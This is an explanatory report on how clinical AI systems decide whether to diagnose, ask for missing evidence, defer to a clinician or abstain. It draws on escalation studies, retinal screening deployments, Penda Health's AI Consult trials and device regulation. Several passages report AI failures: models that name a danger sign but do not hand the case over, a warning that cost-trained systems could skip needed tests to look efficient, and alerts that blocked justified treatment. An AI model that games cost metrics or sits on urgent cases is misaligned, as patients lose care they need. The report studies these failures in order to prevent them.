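Changing the patient's condition or the clinician's availability moves the threshold a long way.

| Situation | Cost of the search | Cost of deferring | Routing back is cheapest if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 | 23 | 38% |
| Unstable patient, so searching delays treatment | 12 | 23 | 92% |
| Clinician in the next room | 5 | 17 | 71% |
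| Clinician several hours away | 5 | 35 | 25% |

In the last row, deferring costs more than diagnosing at once, so a system whose search fails should give its best diagnosis, at a cost of 30. That conclusion depends on the 70% accuracy figure. In practice, a remote clinic might also start a safe treatment while it waits.

When a patient is both unstable and far from a clinician, every number in the table rises, and the best option may be to treat on suspicion, as the treatment threshold allows.

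Models don't reliably recognise when a case is too urgent for a follow-up question. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on invented healthcare episodes in which the model could answer, ask a question, abstain or hand the case to a human. Of the 100 test episodes that called for a human, Qwen3.5-9B handed over 68% and asked a question in 29%, while Llama-3.2-3B handed over 10% and asked a question in 70%. In many of these failures, the model named the danger sign in its written reasons but didn't act on it.

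One researcher set the correct answers without input from clinicians, and larger models may do better. The proposed remedy, a set of rules based on key phrases, cut missed handovers to between 12% and 24%, but it looks fragile because the rules matched none of 30 reworded phrases.

Training a system on cost estimates can create the opposite problem. *ActiveMedAgent* warns that the system could learn to avoid expensive tests for rare or ambiguous cases, which would make it look efficient while delaying necessary care.

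### Who bears the cost of abstaining

A developer who counts only wrong diagnoses and clinician time will give abstaining no penalty, because it adds to neither. Abstaining would then score better than every other option in the example, even though the patient is still ill.

Suppose half of these patients find a doctor later, at a cost of 35 because of the delay, and the other half get no care, at a cost of 60. Abstaining then costs 47.5 on average, more than twice as much as deferring. The system's developer may never see that cost because it falls on the patient and on whoever treats them later.

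The table applies the same invented penalties to Qwen's results in Yang and Wu's experiment, counting 100 for each wrong diagnosis, 23 for each handover and 5 for each question that got an answer. "Left alone" means nobody follows up an abstention or an unanswerable question.

| Policy | Average cost, all unresolved cases handed over | Average cost, unresolved cases left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 23.2 | 31.0 |
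| Diagnose, ask or defer | 28.2 | 31.3 |
| Defer every case | 23.0 | 23.0 |

Sending the cases Qwen abstained on to a clinician would save more than giving it the option to ask a question did. With these costs, Qwen wasn't accurate enough for either policy to beat sending every case to a clinician. The calculation may overstate the benefit of deferral, since it assumes clinicians do equally well on every case and never run out of time.

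### Asking the clinician for a finding

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show that when a system needs only one finding from the clinician, handing over the whole decision can be worse than asking for that finding.

In a simple example, a patient has one of four equally likely diseases, and two yes-or-no findings together identify which one. The system has one finding, such as a pattern in the vital signs, and the clinician has the other from talking to the patient. Each finding alone narrows the list to two diseases, so the system and the clinician are each right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can do better than 50% on average. If the clinician gives the second finding to the system, the system can be right every time.

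The example assumes that the clinician doesn't see the system's finding. A doctor who receives the full record has both findings and can also solve the case. So the example is partly an argument for a good handover. It also supports small requests, such as asking a nurse to examine the breathless woman's legs, because they take less of the clinician's time than a full consultation.

Clinicians can answer only a limited number of requests. Pugnana and colleagues show that, within a fixed limit, the system should ask for input on the cases where it is expected to reduce the system's error most. These aren't always the cases in which the system is least confident, because some of the least confident cases would remain just as uncertain after the clinician answered.

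### Finding the stage where the error began

The calculation so far assumes that the stage to return to is known. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, November 2026) presents a mathematical model for workflows where it is unknown. The model isn't clinical, and the researchers tested it in simulations and on 177 software defects, but its central rule applies to any staged workflow.

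The workflow saves its work at checkpoints. Going back to checkpoint k keeps everything from stages 1 to k and repeats the later stages. If the earliest uncorrected error happened at stage z, going back can remove it only if k is smaller than z, because the saved work includes any error made at or before the checkpoint.

A diagnostic workflow might have history-taking as stage 1, imaging as stage 2 and diagnosis as stage 3. If someone wrongly recorded in stage 1 that the breathless woman had never had a clot, the system could repeat the imaging and diagnosis many times without correcting the error.

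In Zhou and colleagues' three-stage example, the output fails an automated test, and an expert then reports that the error is probably in stage 2.

| Earliest error | Before the test | After the failed test | After the expert's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Stage 1 | 30.0% | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| Stage 2 | 25.0% | 33.8% | 73.7% |
| Stage 3 | 20.0% | 43.2% | 20.2% |

Stage 3 is the most likely source of the error after the failed test, but repeating only that stage has a 43% chance of including the source, which falls to 20% after the report. Repeating stages 2 and 3 then has a 94% chance and keeps the work from stage 1. Starting again has a 99% chance but repeats everything.

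Locating an error helps only if its location would change where the workflow restarts. If starting over is best wherever the error is, even a perfectly accurate report adds nothing. In the simulations, access to an expert improved the net result by about 11% when the workflow had six checkpoints and by about 3% when it had two. To benefit from locating errors, a designer therefore has to save each stage's output separately.

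A wrong estimate of the expert's accuracy can undo the benefit. When the controlling software used an estimate of 78% but only 55% of the reports were right, it did worse than software that never consulted the expert.

Asking the experts about every failure was even worse in a busy system. At the heaviest load, only 37% of workflows finished on time when every failure went to the two experts, compared with 88% when none did and 89% when the software asked selectively. Asking selectively produced 8.7% more net value than never asking, mainly because less work was repeated. On the software defects, the gain was 1.85%, which could be due to chance.

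Language models are still unreliable at locating errors on their own. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models transcripts of failed, non-clinical workflows and asked which step had caused the failure. The best models identified the step in 52% of transcripts averaging 9 steps (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39% of those averaging 29 steps (Claude Opus 4.8). Naming the responsible agent was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 67% of the shorter transcripts and 82% of the longer ones. That may be accurate enough to choose which stage to return to if each agent handles only one. But these models were told that the workflow had failed, and a diagnostic system usually isn't told that its diagnosis is wrong.

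### Which move suits which case

| Move | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Diagnose | No obtainable finding would change the next action, and the model is accurate on similar cases |
| Route back | The system can name the missing item, an earlier stage can probably supply it soon, and the model is known to use such evidence well |
| Defer | The patient is unstable, the search has failed, or the model often errs even with complete evidence |
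| Abstain | A clinician is already responsible for the patient and knows that the system has given no answer |

Abstaining can be harmless in a tool that offers second opinions, because the doctor is still handling the case. It is hard to justify in a tool that patients use on their own, unless the tool hands the case over to a clinician.

Many cases call for using these options in sequence. For the breathless woman, the system could ask about surgery and earlier clots, then call a clinician if she can't remember. Routing back once and then deferring works well when the search takes little effort and a clinician will still be available if it fails.

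Zhou and colleagues' model makes the second condition precise. In a simplified version, an expert is free now, but other requests will arrive before the first repair attempt ends. The workflow should ask for help now if asking later would take the expert away from more valuable work. If there will be spare capacity later, it should try the repair first and ask only if that fails. A hospital system could apply the same reasoning at the end of a shift, when a doctor who is free now may be gone in an hour.

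A second search for the same item needs its own calculation. The first failure is evidence that the item is hard to get, so a 60% chance of finding it may have fallen below the 38% needed in the example. The money and time already spent shouldn't affect the decision.

If the patient is unstable, the system should instead hand over the case first and search afterwards. It can also do both at once by alerting the clinician and requesting the missing blood test while the case waits in the queue. The search then adds little delay, and the clinician may have the result by the time they open the case.

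## Evidence checks in clinics, devices and regulation

Eye clinics used a simple evidence-sufficiency check years before language models could take a patient's history. Screening software examines photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage caused by diabetes (diabetic retinopathy). If a photograph is too dark or blurred to read, the software rejects it and the operator takes another.

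### Retaking a poor photograph: IDx-DR

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnosis without a clinician checking the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training.

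For each patient, they followed these steps:

1. The operator takes four photographs, two of each eye.
2. The software checks the focus, colour, exposure and area of retina shown. If the photographs aren't good enough, it reports whether the problem is the view or the quality.
3. The operator can try up to three times. If all three sets fail, the patient gets eye drops that widen the pupils.
4. The operator can then try up to three more times.
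5. If the photographs still fail, the software gives no diagnosis and reports insufficient quality.

The software gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 patients with a reliable reference diagnosis. The table shows when those results came.

| Attempt that succeeded | Share of patients with a result |
|---|---|
| First set | 64.7% |
| Second or third set, without drops | 11.7% |
| First set after drops | 19.7% |
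| Later sets after drops | 3.9% |

Changing the conditions by using drops worked much better than trying again without them. By these figures, the two retakes without drops produced a result for about 30% of the patients whose first set had failed. The first set after drops then produced a result for about 71% of those who still had none.

The other 33 patients never got a usable set of photographs, and ten of them had retinopathy that needed attention. Among patients whose photographs the software could read, it found 173 of the 198 with such disease, or 87%. A clinic that treated the unreadable cases as normal would have found 173 of 208, or 83%, below the trial's 85% target. Referring all 33 to an eye doctor would have raised the figure to 88% but led to 23 unnecessary referrals.

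### The same software without retakes

A German hospital used IDx-DR with much less opportunity to return to the imaging stage. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, studied 875 patients with diabetes who were admitted between February 2020 and November 2021. Staff could not retake photographs that the software rejected. They also did not use eye drops to widen the pupils, because this can be risky for some patients and a screening clinic may have no eye doctor.

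Only 63.4% of the patients got a result. Staff couldn't get the photographs in 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected them in 26.1%. The US trial had a similar rate at the first attempt, when about 62% of patients had usable photographs. The patients were different, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests how much of the trial's 96.1% came from the retakes and drops.

Photographs were missing more often in some groups of patients than in others. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, while those with rejected photographs were 61. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. Staff also failed to get photographs from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Photographs were therefore more likely to be missing for some of the patients who most needed them, which is another reason not to treat a missing photograph as a normal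 result.

A medical student's photographs improved with practice. The software rejected 46.9% of them on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months during the pandemic, it rejected 18.8%.

The quality check doesn't seem to have been unreasonably strict. Only 5.1% of the available cases had photographs that the software rejected but eye doctors could read.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

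Retaking a retinal photograph is much harder when the clinic is dark and crowded and the staff are short of time. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use Google's retinal software at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses had previously sent their photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for a result, which the software could give in under ten minutes.

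Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit a rejected photograph. Slow internet connections added to the delay. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours, while people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

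Clinics told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The trip could mean a long journey and unpaid time off work, sometimes for an eye that the nurse thought looked healthy. Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, so each unnecessary referral took an appointment from another patient.

The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring the patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This is still deferral, but the patient travels only if necessary. It works because specialists can sometimes read an image that the software can't, and they can also use the rest of the record.

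A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, ran from December 2018 to March 2020, with retinal specialists checking every image. Of its 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) needed a referral. That total combines disease, poor vision and unreadable photographs, so it doesn't show how many people had to travel only because of a bad photograph. Google's system has since gone into routine use at the Aravind Eye Hospital in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of a sample of its results from 45 sites there.

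In later trials, more patients completed eye examinations or attended referrals when AI made the result available during the visit. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review, describes a US trial in which every young person offered an AI eye examination at a diabetes appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those given the usual referral elsewhere. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients attended a referral when they heard the AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human reader.

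Even with an immediate result, nearly half of the Rwandan patients didn't go. *Evaluation of the efficacy of artificial intelligence based screening for diabetic retinopathy* also found a relatively high no-show rate after positive screens with LumineticsCore, the current name of IDx-DR. These patients knew they might have an eye disease. Patients told only that their photograph was blurred may be even less likely to go.

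### AI Consult in Nairobi

A primary care visit, unlike a single photograph, has no known standard to check against, and the missing item could be almost anything. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in Nairobi where a clinician named Njeri listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. A specialist later confirmed it. Njeri credits AI Consult, a tool that checks her work, and thinks she would have sent the child home without it.

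Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult into its electronic records. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and see patients on their own. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, the tests or the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colours:

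- Green means that it has no concerns.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read.
- Red means a serious concern. It appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician can then continue without changing anything.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues report on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

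The table shows the main results. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, no AI Consult | Visits with an error, AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

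The effect on the choice of tests was the smallest and least certain. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

The physicians also rated the clinicians' notes, which may not match what the clinicians did. By the end of the study, notes in the AI Consult group were about a fifth longer. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only started recording the answers during the study would be rated higher without having changed the visit. This matters most for history-taking, where the improvement was largest. The physicians also agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

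### The alert load

AI Consult produced 155,450 responses in about 20,600 visits, or about 7.5 per visit. Many were green or yellow and did not interrupt anyone, but at the start of the study, 45% of visits in the AI Consult group had at least one red alert on the first check of a field. By the end, this fell to 35%, while the rate in the other group stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians in the AI Consult group seem to have learned to fill some gaps before the software flagged them.

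At first, showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with the last response in at least one category still red. Penda then made the software more reliable, appointed respected colleagues to promote it and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to about 20% in the AI Consult group, whose clinicians saw the alerts, and stayed near 40% in the group that did not see them.

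The designers chose to give a red alert when vital signs were missing, because a clinician can't sensibly choose tests without them. Their first version also gave red alerts for missing parts of the history. These requests were reasonable but too many for a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics didn't have.

That last change reduces pointless alerts, but it can hide a critical gap, such as a missing scan that requires a referral. Marking the test as unobtainable and showing it once would avoid this.

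Red alerts identified weak diagnoses fairly well. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final response about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. Error rates for tests showed no such pattern, at 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green. The red figure is imprecise because few visits ended with a red alert about tests. But a green response did not indicate that the clinician had ordered the right tests, which is a serious limitation for a tool meant to detect missing evidence.

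The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. Clinicians who received more alerts spent longer with patients and made fewer treatment errors than colleagues with similar cases, so some of the extra time was probably worthwhile, though longer visits also make other patients wait longer.

### The randomised trial

The first study showed that records improved, but it didn't show that patients were healthier. Eight days later, about 4% of patients in each group told Penda they weren't feeling better, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance.

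A separate trial, published in June 2026, measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

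Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. The two groups of clinicians were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. They estimate the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

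As in the first study, the records improved. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult.

An expert panel of six family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged 91.8% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Ignored alerts are therefore a likely reason for the weak effect on patients, though most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does.

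Diabetes testing is an example of evidence that was still missing at the end of the visit. Clinicians with AI Consult tested only 74 of the 1,447 adults they classified as at risk of type 2 diabetes (5.1%), and clinicians without it tested 92 of 1,578 (5.8%). These counts don't show whether AI Consult failed to suggest the test or clinicians didn't follow the suggestion.

The trial tested GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. A better model might write better alerts, but it wouldn't by itself make a clinician act on them.

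### Why an alert is different from an automatic return

IDx-DR withholds the diagnosis and automatically sends the operator back to take another photograph until one is usable or the attempts run out. AI Consult only advises the clinician. If it flags that nobody has examined the breathless woman's legs, the clinician still has to read the alert, agree with it, examine her and record the result. The gap can remain if any of these steps doesn't happen.

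Clinicians may not see every alert. Early in the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage of the study, alerts didn't always appear on the screen, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the ones for this infant.

An alert can also come too late. Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had usually explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable changing it. Running the check after the clinician filled in each field solved this for those who typed during the visit, but some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and Penda had to persuade them to change how they worked.

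Alerts can also create a loop. In an early version, acknowledging a red alert started a new check of the note the clinician was still typing, which could trigger another red alert. The engineers found the problem in testing and fixed it. In a fully automatic workflow, the same fault could have sent a case back repeatedly.

Leaving the decision to a clinician does have advantages, because the clinician can reject bad advice and may know something the software has missed. One Penda clinician complained that AI Consult gave a red alert for prescribing an injection, even though the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. A system that blocked treatment until the alert cleared would have delayed the right treatment.

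An automatic return is therefore most suitable when the software can verify the missing item itself, staff can supply it in minutes, and waiting for it won't delay urgent care. A retinal photograph meets all three conditions, as do vital signs in most patients. For a test at another hospital, an alert is safer, but the clinic needs to track whether anyone acts on it.

Software that questions the patient directly can fill some gaps before a clinician is involved, as AMIE did before appointments in Boston, but it can't measure blood pressure or take a blood sample. AI Consult was limited differently, because it had access only to what the clinician had typed. In three of the 12 patient safety reports from the 2025 study, the main problem was limited history or documentation, or the patient left before the visit was complete, and no alert could have helped.

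### What regulators ask about missing inputs

Regulators treat these tools differently depending on what the software does and who uses it. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for its advice. IDx-DR can't qualify because it analyses retinal images. A tool like AI Consult, which reads typed notes and gives its reasons to a clinician, might qualify. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

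The FDA's 2022 guidance on this exemption recommends that the software tell the clinician about missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. The agency issued a revised version in January 2026, and developers should work from that text. A list of unknown findings, which guardrailed AMIE's notes lacked, would be a straightforward way to follow the 2022 recommendation.

A manufacturer seeking authorisation for a device has to provide evidence of its performance. The IDx-DR trial is a useful example because Abràmoff and colleagues reported the device's accuracy and the share of patients with usable photographs. A manufacturer that left out that share could make a device look more accurate by having it reject every difficult image.

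The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for diagnosis. The software must perform reliably for its intended use, and manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible, which would include the risk from an unreadable or missing input. IDx-DR is a class IIa device under European rules, the second-lowest of the four main risk classes.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI medical devices that an outside body must assess, such as class IIa devices. Manufacturers must design the system so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate, describe the input data it needs. Hospitals and clinics must follow the instructions for use and, if they control the input data, ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. These duties were due to apply to these devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed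 postponing them in November 2025.

The duty to follow the instructions could matter a great deal in practice, because the German hospital's results show how differently a device can perform when a clinic leaves out the retakes and eye drops. None of these rules sets a general standard for how much evidence a diagnosis needs, so a developer still has to choose one and justify it for the intended patients.

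Some tools fall outside device regulation. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. The trial still had ethics approval and an independent safety board, but Penda itself set the rule that missing vital signs should trigger a red alert.
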